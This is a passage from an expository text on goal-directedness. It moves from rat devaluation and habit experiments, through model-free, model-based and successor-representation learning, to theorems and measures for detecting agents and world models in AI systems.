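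So we can't always say simply whether a rat still wants the sugar. On the same day, the same rat may hold back from the action just before the sugar but still perform the earlier action that leads up to it. Balleine and colleagues think that different processes control the two actions. The last action is sensitive to the food's immediate attraction, while the earlier one depends on what the rat has learned about the food's value by consuming it.

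Incentive learning also makes negative results hard to interpret. When rats shift from hunger to thirst, their pressing changes only if they have previously had sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to want sugar solution more, and sees no change in their pressing. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the pressing isn't goal-directed.

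### When training makes a habit

The standard evidence for habits is that animals stop responding to devaluation after a lot of training. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less for a devalued food if they had earned it 100 times, but not if they had earned it 500 times. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe this as a general tendency of actions repeated very often under constant conditions. Such a habit saves effort and does no harm as long as the food stays good.

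*Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports a clear case of insensitivity to a reward's loss of value. Rats could press one lever for cocaine or another for water sweetened with saccharin, and they preferred the saccharin. Over three days, injections made them ill after they drank it, and their intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. Yet in a test without rewards, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as did rats without the aversion. A lack of incentive learning, in which an animal learns a reward's new value by experiencing it again, probably doesn't explain this, because the rats had tasted the saccharin on the second and third days, after the first illness.

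But long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. The schedule of rewards seems to matter. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of presses, so pressing faster brings more rewards. On an interval schedule, a press brings a reward only after some time has passed, and extra presses before then bring nothing. Rats on interval schedules tend to form habits more readily, perhaps because pressing more brings them little extra reward. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control even seemed to grow with training on ratio schedules.

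The effect has been even harder to produce in humans. In an early experiment, people who trained for three days kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who trained for one day did not. But in 2018 the psychologist Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. Four laboratories then found no overall effect of the amount of training in a joint experiment, which Eva Pool and colleagues published in 2022. Another analysis of the data suggested that more training did produce habits in people with little emotional stress, whereas more stressed people responded habitually from the start. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs a separate test.

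Time pressure gives clearer results. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019), people spent several days practising which key to press for each of a few symbols, then learned that some of the correct keys had changed. With enough time they pressed the new key, but when they had to respond within a fraction of a second they often pressed the old one. The experiment changed the correct key rather than the value of a reward, so it isn't a devaluation test. Still, it suggests that people in the earlier experiments may have formed habits that didn't show because they had time to override them.

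This fits the view in *Actions and Habits* that a goal-directed system and a habit system run in parallel and both contribute to how much the animal presses. Devaluation would then remove only the goal-directed contribution, and a given press could be both goal-directed and habitual. Researchers have proposed algorithms for both systems, with only the goal-directed one using a model of the world.

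### Pigeons, chicks and wasps

Some animals keep doing things that prevent them from getting what they seem to want. In an *omission schedule*, the experimenter withholds the reward whenever the animal performs a certain response. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that food followed the signal. The schedule then changed so that pecking the signal cancelled the food. If the pigeon got food every time it held back, ΔP for pecking (the probability of food after a peck minus the probability without one) was 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible value.

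The pigeon stopped pecking after a while because the signal no longer went with food. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in the 40 trials recorded, and Heyes and Dickinson say that the cycle can often go on indefinitely. A belief that pecking brings food can't explain this pattern, because the pigeon resumed pecking after trials on which it held back and got food, which should have taught it that holding back works.

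The psychologist Wayne Hershberger set young chicks a similar problem in the 1980s. He put a chick in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. If the chick walked towards the bowl at 10 centimetres a second, the bowl moved away at 20, and the gap grew by 10 centimetres every second. If the chick walked away, the bowl caught up with it. The chicks kept running after the bowl and reached the food only about 30% of the time.

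In a farmyard, the same chick would easily meet the standard of plasticity and persistence. The runway experiment shows that this flexibility is limited to varying its route to the food. The chick apparently can't stop approaching, even when approaching keeps the food away.

The best-known story about an inflexible animal is less reliable. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow as food for its young, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, and then drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre got one wasp to do this forty times in a row. Dennett and many others have retold the story as proof that behaviour that looks thoughtful can be mindless.

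In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to Fabre and found that the retellings leave out his repeat of the experiment with wasps from another colony. After Fabre had moved the cricket two or three times, these wasps dragged it straight in without another inspection. So at least some wasps of this kind can drop the routine when it keeps failing, and the wasp can no longer serve as the standard example of an animal that can't change its routine. This doesn't show that they are goal-directed by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, because Fabre changed neither the value of the cricket nor the effect of dragging it.

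Tests closer to devaluation are possible in insects. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues taught thirsty crickets that an odour came with water, and then let them drink their fill. Crickets with little training no longer responded to the odour, while crickets with a lot of training still did. This looks much like the shift to habit in rats. However, the water followed the odour whatever the crickets did, as in the experiment with the rats and the sugar cue. The result shows that an insect's response can depend on the current value of an outcome, but it can't show that the insect believes anything about what its own behaviour causes. To test that, researchers would need to teach insects two actions for two different rewards, devalue one reward, and then test the insects without giving them either.

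### Are the criteria too strict?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that no single experiment can show whether an animal has beliefs and desires. Every test of a hypothesis also relies on background assumptions, and if the test fails, one of those may be wrong instead. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and their case of the thirsty rats is an example. They claim only that their criteria are useful in practice. They think the greater danger is explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires too readily, which people do even for sunflowers that turn to the light. Anyone who thinks that animals have beliefs should be able to say what would count as evidence against it.

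Allen and Bekoff also argued that the chicks could be acting for a goal, since getting food on 30% of attempts might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl brings food. Heyes and Dickinson replied by pointing to the pigeon's cycles of pecking and holding back. This reply is strong for the pigeon, which resumes pecking because holding back has worked, but it is weaker for the chicks unless their approaches follow the same pattern.

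There is a deeper disagreement about where to test animals. Ethologists prefer to study an animal in conditions as close as possible to the environment it evolved in, because natural selection shaped its abilities there, as Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain in *Cognitive Ethology*. A runway where the food bowl moves away as the chick approaches is very different from those conditions. But Heyes and Dickinson need unnatural conditions, because an animal that evolution has equipped with good responses will behave sensibly in its normal environment whether or not it understands what its actions lead to. Running has to stop working before an experimenter can distinguish a chick that simply runs to its food from one that knows running will get it there.

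Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an animal's mental states could show up in behaviour that fails both criteria. For example, a predator may have a "search image" of its prey, or a bee may have a "cognitive map" of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that such a state is about something for the animal itself, unless the state can guide behaviour that makes sense given what it is about.

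Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, argues against fixing a definition before doing the experiments. Chemists began with rough marks of gold, such as colour, hardness and density, compared many samples, and revised the concept once they understood atomic structure. If they had defined gold by its colour and hardness, they would have had to call anything with those two properties gold. Allen expects the concept of a mental state that is about something to develop in the same way, through comparisons across species.

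The two criteria have held up fairly well by this standard. They began as a philosophical proposal about belief and desire, and they turned out to match differences in the brain that nobody could have predicted from the wording alone. They have also needed revision, because experiments on incentive learning showed that a rat's wants don't simply follow its bodily needs. They are harder to defend as a test of whether an animal has any goals at all. A rat whose lever pressing has become a habit may still search its cage for food in a way that depends on what it expects and wants. The criteria apply to one action at a time, so a failure shows at most that this action, after this training, isn't goal-directed.

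## Does an agent need a model of the world?

Some rats stop pressing a lever once they dislike the food it brings, while others keep pressing out of habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the rats that stop are using goal-directed control, which relies on a *world model*, an internal representation of what would follow from each available action. They proposed that a habit needs only a stored number for each action.

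*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers use it for programs that generate video and for learned simulators. Others use it to mean a representation of how things are now, such as a map that researchers decode from a language model's internal states. For choosing actions, the important ability is predicting what each action would lead to.

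### Three things a learner can store

The Q-learner with two states, A and B, shows the difference. In A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while "right" gives 0 and leads to B, where "press" gives 10. After many runs with a discount factor of 0.9, the learner has stored values of 1 for "left", about 9 for "right" and 10 for "press". In A it compares 1 with 9 and goes right. In this *model-free* control, the 9 summarizes the rewards that have tended to follow "right", but the learner has no record that "right" leads to B or that the reward comes from a lever.

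A *model-based* learner stores where each action leads and what reward it brings, then uses this to calculate the value of each action when it has to choose. If it has stored that "right" leads to B and that pressing there brings a reward of 10, it calculates that going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Daw and colleagues call this tree search, because the possible futures branch at every choice. The branches soon become too many to follow. With five actions available at each step, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of ten actions.

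Between these two is the *successor representation*, which stores how much time the learner can expect to spend in each state from now on, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for turning this into a value. The learner multiplies the expected time in each state by the reward it gets there, and adds up the results. Going right from A means being in A now, with weight 1, and in B one step later, with weight 0.9. The value is

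(1 × 0) + (0.9 × 10) = 9.

The learner can acquire these weights by the same temporal-difference method as Q-learning, with visits to a state in place of rewards. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between storing predictions and having a full model. A learner with a full model can answer almost any question about the future if it has enough time. A learner that relies on stored predictions can answer only some of those questions, but it answers them quickly.

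### What happens when something changes

All three learners value "right" at 9, so they behave the same way in A. Suppose the lever in B stops giving a reward. An experimenter puts each learner directly into B, where it presses the lever several times without reward, and then returns it to A.

The model-free learner has lowered its value for "press" to 0, but its value for "right" is still about 9, so it goes right. It can correct that value only by going right again. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 4.5 after one trip, then to 2.25, 1.125 and 0.56, so the learner makes four useless trips before "left" has the higher value. The other two learners switch at once. The model-based learner calculates the value of "right" as 0.9 × 0 = 0. The learner with the successor representation still predicts that it will end up in B, but it now multiplies that prediction by a reward of 0.

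These two respond differently when "right" starts to lead somewhere else. Adding a passage between A and B lets the learners discover this change without going back to A. The extra step lowers the value of "right" to 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. After training, the experimenter reroutes the passage to an empty room and puts each learner in the passage to find this out. The lever in B still gives a reward of 10, but going right no longer leads there.

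| Change, learned away from A | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever in B stops paying | "Right" worth 9: goes right | "Right" worth 0: goes left | "Right" worth 0: goes left |
| Passage leads to an empty room | "Right" worth 8.1: goes right | "Right" worth 8.1: goes right | "Right" worth 0: goes left |

The successor representation fails after the second change because it stores its prediction for A as a single total. The learner has learned where the passage now leads, but its stored weight of 0.81 for reaching B from A doesn't change until it sets out from A again. The model-based learner stored the passage as a separate link, so it only has to replace that link.

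### Why a brain might use both

Daw and colleagues argue that animals rely on stored values as well as looking ahead, even though looking ahead is much more flexible, because each method is more accurate in some circumstances. On their account, the brain uses whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value.

An agent with a model can make better use of scarce experience. The Q-learner's first reward for pressing changed nothing in A until its next run, whereas a model-based learner could have used that reward in A immediately. But searching through a model takes a lot of computation, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds hardly any. They also assume that the world may change, so old observations gradually become less relevant and neither method ever becomes certain.

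Daw and colleagues simulated a rat pressing a lever and then putting its head into a food tray. Early in training, the model-based system's estimates were more certain for both actions. After long training, stored values controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not the move to the tray, which is one step away. When the simulated rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, it had less experience of each action, and the model-based system still controlled both after long training. Real rats had shown much the same pattern, although Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the food tray was more limited than the rest.

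Studies of brain damage give the proposal some independent support. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or to its dopamine supply, still press less for a devalued food after training that would make other rats press from habit. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes rats keep pressing even after moderate training. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* reports that interfering with one prefrontal area shifted people towards model-free choices.

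The theory also offers a new explanation of incentive learning, the finding that rats often have to taste a food again before its new value affects their pressing. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system lacks the new value until then. Daw and colleagues suggest that the system already has an estimate of the new value, but that the estimate is too uncertain to override the stored value until the rat tastes the food again. If so, rats whose habit system has been disabled shouldn't need to taste the food again, whereas the usual explanation predicts that they still would.

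The theory is harder to test by varying only the amount of training. Long training often fails to produce habits, and the theory's defenders can always suggest that the task was complicated enough to keep the model-based system in control. To rule this out, experimenters would need to estimate each system's uncertainty separately from the behaviour. Researchers also disagree about whether the two systems compete at all. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls the idea that they compete the competitive view, and proposes instead that actions and habits work together.

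### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

A rat that passes a devaluation test isn't necessarily looking ahead, because a learner that uses the successor representation would pass it too. The test changes the value of an outcome, which is the kind of change such a learner can adjust to using its stored predictions.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people with both kinds of change. In a simplified version of the task, one starting point leads through a middle state to a reward of 10, and another leads through a different middle state to a reward of 1. People learn both sequences, then continue training from the middle states only. For some people the two rewards have been swapped, while for others the rewards stay where they were but each middle state now leads to the opposite end. They then choose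 between the starting points. Both changes swap the values of the starting points, so the right response in either case is to switch.

In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed routes, as one would expect if they relied at least partly on stored predictions of which states follow. Someone who used only stored values would switch after neither change, and someone who always looked ahead would switch after both. A mixture of these two strategies can't produce the difference either. If people looked ahead on 60% of occasions and used stored values on the rest, about 60% of their choices would switch after either change.

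*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* considers another possible explanation alongside data from 130 low-risk drinkers. People might always look ahead but learn about rewards faster than they learn about routes. The study simulated a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. In the example with the passage, one unrewarded press would lower this learner's estimate for the lever from 10 to 1. "Right" would then be worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so the learner would go left. After one trip through the rerouted passage, however, it would still estimate a 70% chance of reaching B and value "right" at 5.67. It would need six such trips to switch to "left". A difference between the two conditions therefore doesn't by itself prove that people store predictions.

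The same study included a third kind of change, in which an option that people had learned to avoid became the best one. This is difficult for the successor representation because its predictions depend on what the learner usually does. Suppose a road from A forks, and the learner has always taken the branch with a reward of 2 over the one with a reward of 0. If the reward on the other branch rises to 20, the learner's prediction at A gives that branch no weight, because the learner never went there.

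Even a model-free learner can pass some of these tests if it has time to think between learning and choosing. It could keep a record of past steps, such as "in A, went right, reached B", and replay them while resting. Each replay would update the value of "right" as a real trip does, so four replays would lower it from 9 to 0.56. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports a similar effect in people. Its 24 participants played a thief looking for the buildings with the most money, and had to change their first choice after the later rewards changed. Replay during breaks supported this adjustment, so the participants may have done some of the planning before they faced the choice. But a learner that replays its past needs a record of which state followed which action, and such a record is already a simple model.

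### Does looking ahead give a system reasons?

Butlin's 2022 condition for minimal agency doesn't require a model, and DQN meets it with stored values alone. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) allows for a range of forms of agency and proposes that a model makes a more demanding form possible. He argues that artificial systems that search forward through a model of their surroundings are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

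The passage example shows why this is plausible. The passage ends in an empty room, which is a good reason to go left. The model-based learner has an internal state that represents this fact, uses the fact in its calculation, and goes left as a result. If the passage led to B again, the learner would go right as soon as it found out. The model-free learner's 8.1 comes from many past trips, and nothing in it corresponds to the passage. This learner may be going right because of past events, but it doesn't take any fact about its present situation into account as a reason.

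However, people often seem to act for reasons without looking ahead. A driver who brakes at a red light does so from habit, and if someone asks why she braked, "the light was red" is a good answer. Daw and colleagues say that their two systems are "pursuing identical rational ends" and that stored values are sometimes the better guide to those ends. It would be strange if a rat stopped acting for reasons just when its habit had become more reliable than its search. Someone who shares Butlin's view could reply that the driver, unlike a purely model-free learner, also knows what happens to people who drive through red lights, and that she would go if the police waved her on.

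Looking ahead may also not be enough for acting for reasons. A route planner searches through a map and compares the results, but few people would say that it has reasons for its choice of road. Butlin's earlier requirement of learning would exclude a planner whose programmer supplied the map, but not one that had learned the map by driving around, and it is hard to see why learning the map should give a planner reasons. Both planners can work out whether a road leads to the destination, but not whether the destination is worth reaching. Forward search isn't sufficient if acting for a reason requires a system to recognise that a fact counts in favour of an action, and not only to use the fact in a calculation.

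Learners between the two extremes make it difficult to draw the line at search. A learner with the successor representation responds when the lever stops giving a reward but not when the passage moves. A learner that has replayed its past during a break makes the same choice as the model-based learner, because of the same fact, without searching when it acts. If the first learner responds to some reasons and the second acts for reasons, then the distinction depends on which facts can change a system's choice without retraining, and this is a matter of degree.

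### Can an agent be competent without a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps observing and reacting to its surroundings doesn't need to represent them internally. Two decades earlier, Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had claimed to prove nearly the opposite, that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) think that this theorem proves much less than its reputation suggests. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always does the same thing in the same state. A device that did one thing in every state would meet this condition, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

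Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that are competent at many different goals. Their theorem assumes a simple world with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions. It receives a goal and chooses its actions based on that goal, without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

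The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to some depth *n*, it has to meet the condition

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would repair the machine or report the fault 90% of the time, this agent has to manage it at least 72% of the time. It makes no difference how the agent was trained or what goes on inside it.

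The theorem then says that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can work out, approximately, the probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that succeeds as often as the best possible one (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The result is weaker for rare events. If an action has an unusual effect once in a hundred times, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that effect.

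In the proof, an observer learns about the agent's model by offering it a choice between goals. Suppose a lever pays out with some probability that the agent may have learned and the observer wants to know. For its next ten presses, the agent can aim to get either at most *r* payouts or more than *r*. When *r* = 0, a competent agent will choose "more than 0" unless payouts are very rare. As *r* increases, "at most *r*" eventually becomes the better bet, and the agent switches to it. If the lever pays out 30% of the time, the agent switches at *r* = 3, because the chance of at most 2 payouts is about 38% and the chance of at most 3 is about 65%. The observer can then infer that the probability is roughly 3 in 10. More presses make the estimate more precise, which is why deeper goals reveal a more accurate model.

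Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve with its next action, and prove that its behaviour puts no limits on any of these probabilities. To get a payout on the next press, an agent only needs to know which of two levers is better. It will choose the same lever whether the two pay out 99% and 98% of the time or 2% and 1%. It needs to know how often a lever pays only when it has to bet on the results of several presses.

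The theorem requires an agent to be competent at every goal up to depth *n*, which no real agent is likely to be, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a version of the method on agents that did not meet this requirement, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which decreased as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random, and to agents competent at fewer goals.

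The theorem is a serious problem for the hope of reaching general competence without learning how the world works. It doesn't refute every use of Brooks's idea, because it doesn't apply to systems with only one goal, and many successful systems have only one. The Q-learner with its three numbers is competent in its small world but can't be given a different goal. The same is true of DQN playing for the score of one game.

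### A model that nobody consults, and a model without a goal

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could instead look up its actions in a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It would be as competent as the theorem requires, and an observer could extract an accurate model from its choices. But like the Q-learner, it would never compare two futures. So the theorem can't establish that a competent agent meets Butlin's condition of forward search.

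The table would also fail the test with the passage. If someone rerouted the passage, every entry that relied on it would be wrong until somebody rewrote the table. The theorem assumes that the world's rules stay the same and that the agent can take on new goals, which resembles a change of reward more than a change of route. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals.

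The theorem establishes that competence requires a model, but not the converse. Richens and colleagues describe an agent's goals, model and policy (how it behaves) as related so that any two determine the third. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a model and a policy and looks for the goal. Their own method takes a policy and its goals and recovers the model. A model alone does not determine the goal or the policy.

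A weather simulation, for example, predicts how a storm will develop but doesn't try to cause or prevent it. Some researchers consider agents unsafe, so they want to build powerful AI systems as passive oracles, which predict but don't act. Such an oracle could correctly predict everything in the example, including that the passage leads to B and that the lever there gives a reward of 10, without trying to reach the lever. But if someone added a rule to take whichever action has the highest predicted reward, the system would go right, using the same model.

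## Can goal-directedness be measured, and what do language-model agents show?

A weather simulation and a reward-seeking system can contain the same world model, so finding a model inside a system doesn't show that it has a goal. Several groups of AI researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour instead. They start from Dennett's idea that we can credit a system with a goal when doing so helps predict what it does, and try to make that idea precise enough to calculate.

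### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description gives the system's output for each input directly. An *agent* description names a function that the system optimises, and the outputs follow from that. After observing the system, one can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is that the system is an agent:

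P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

In words, the odds after watching are the odds before watching, multiplied by how much better the agent description predicted the behaviour.

In the earlier example, the mouse chooses the branch towards the cheese at ten forks in a row. The chance of this route is about 35% if the mouse wants the cheese and chooses correctly nine times in ten, but only about 0.1% if it is a device that follows a random list of ten turns. Someone who initially thought the mouse was equally likely to be an agent or a device should now be 99.7% sure that it is an agent. Someone who initially put the chance of an agent at one in a thousand should now put it at only 26%. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the starting point, and call it a subjective probability.

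The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the mouse's goal. If the mouse was equally likely to be heading for any of the maze's 1,024 dead ends, this route also has only a 0.1% chance under the agent description, so one run doesn't favor either description.

### Changing how the world works

A system with a goal should behave differently when the way to reach that goal changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

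Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It steps left or right and may find some cheese, which is sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. The floor is icy, so the mouse may slip. Suppose the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips to the opposite side on 10% of its steps. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82.

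If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips on 80% of its steps, stepping right gives it a (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26 chance of getting the cheese, while stepping left gives it a 0.74 chance. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese and knows about the ice should start stepping left.

Kenton and colleagues draw the example as a causal graph with three variables:

step (D) → position (X) → cheese (U).

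Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which governs how it depends on the variable before it. The step's mechanism is the mouse's policy, the position's is the iciness of the floor, and the cheese's is how often it lies on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from it to any other mechanism that responds. The mouse's policy responds to both the iciness and the distribution of the cheese, so it receives an arrow from each.

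A further experiment shows what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so the arrow from the iciness disappears. The arrow from the distribution of the cheese can't be removed this way, because nothing else in the graph depends on the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains after this kind of intervention. A variable is a utility, meaning something an agent is after, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a decision if a terminal arrow reaches its mechanism. Here the cheese is the utility and the step is the decision.

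A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because if someone rewired it so that switching on cooled the room, it would still switch on whenever the room was cold. The test resembles contingency degradation, in which an experimenter changes what a rat's lever presses achieve and sees whether the rat presses less.

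The method can also find two agents in a program that looks like one. In *actor-critic* learning, a form of reinforcement learning, one part of a program (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part (the actor) chooses actions based on those predictions. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies an actor whose utility is the critic's rating and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Someone who drew the graph with the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence its reward, even though the two parts together do influence it.

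Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on when the experimenter makes the change. A frozen Q-learner won't adapt when its lever stops giving rewards, but it would have learned a different policy if the lever had stopped giving them before training. So the frozen learner counts as an agent only if we consider it together with its training. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary thought most people would find it very odd to call a system plus the process that created it an agent.

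### Measuring how much a goal helps

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the choice of which variables count as mechanisms is arbitrary. A researcher can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, but the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if the description includes them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replace that method's yes-or-no answer with a score for how well a given utility function predicts the system's behavior.

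To calculate the score, one needs to know what behaviour a utility predicts. Real agents make mistakes, so it would be too strict to predict perfect behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of success that is possible, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions about the agent beyond how well it does. The score is that of the policy *q* in this set that best predicts the system:

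score = max over *q* of the average of Σ [log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it does, *n* is the number of options it has, and the sum runs over all its decisions. The average is over the system's own behaviour. The second logarithm is the score from guessing at random, so the result is the improvement over that score.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best *q* also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

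0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues give this mouse a score of 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits, as did the barometer that was right nine times in ten, because the calculation is the same.

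A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because avoiding the cheese that often is just as unlikely to be an accident as reaching it equally often. They suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than random, if that seems more natural.

The measure handles one of the contrived goals that Abel and colleagues describe, a reward that is always zero. Every policy then does equally well, the most random one chooses its actions purely by chance, and the score is 0. But a reward for doing exactly what the system does still gives any system without randomness the highest possible score. Orseau and colleagues reduce this problem by treating simpler goals as more probable from the start. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals only over variables that exclude the system's own actions.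 For example, they think scoring a language model on a goal that concerns only the text it writes would reveal little.

One test of the measure used a simulated agent that had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares while a wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. Widening the target from one square to four lowered the best policy's goal-directedness score, measured against its own reward, from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies reach a wide target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. But when the score was instead measured against the utility that best predicted the agent's moves, it stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a utility that rewarded only those few squares predicted its moves better than the reward it was actually optimising.

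An agent that followed the best policy except for occasional random moves, at the lowest rate tested, scored only 2.4 for the reward that policy was meant to maximise, while the best-fitting utility scored 26.1. This is probably because the measure uses a model of behaviour in which harmful mistakes are rarer than harmless ones, whereas this agent was just as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else. A low score may therefore mean that a system's mistakes don't fit the model, even if it has the goal.

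The score also covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. A rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it to get food may behave identically, and would then get the same score, until the food goes bad. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the measure with changes to the surroundings, as in *Discovering Agents*, to separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the observed behavior.

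### Empty mazes, black holes and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this measure using variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze has no cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as trying to get cheese, so they conclude that the definition is too broad. MacDermott and colleagues have a good reply, since they prove that a system always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed.

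This answer is weak if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because an empty maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. But the example shows that the measure can miss a goal. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese may want it very much, yet it scores 0 for getting cheese, the same as a mouse that is only exercising. The cat at the empty mousehole raised the same problem for the cybernetic definition of purpose.

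In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof covers this case, because the mouse's choices do have effects along the way. However, the step in the proof that gives a score of 0 requires only that all policies earn the same utility. The mouse therefore scores 0 here as well, unless some routes into the hole give it more utility than others, in which case it has something to pursue.

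Their objection that one can always specify a goal more finely is more serious. Two goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation observed so far, such as getting cheese and getting mozzarella, get the same score, as they should, because the evidence doesn't distinguish them. But the grid with the wide target shows that a narrower goal can score higher than the one a policy was optimised for, so the highest score doesn't reliably identify a system's goal.

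Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that move simultaneously as they compete for one piece of cheese. The best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do, so a model of one mouse has to include a model of the other, which has to include a model of the first. Game theorists can solve such problems by looking for a pair of policies where neither mouse would gain by changing only its own, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A mouse's behavior can also have more than one explanation. If it walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell.

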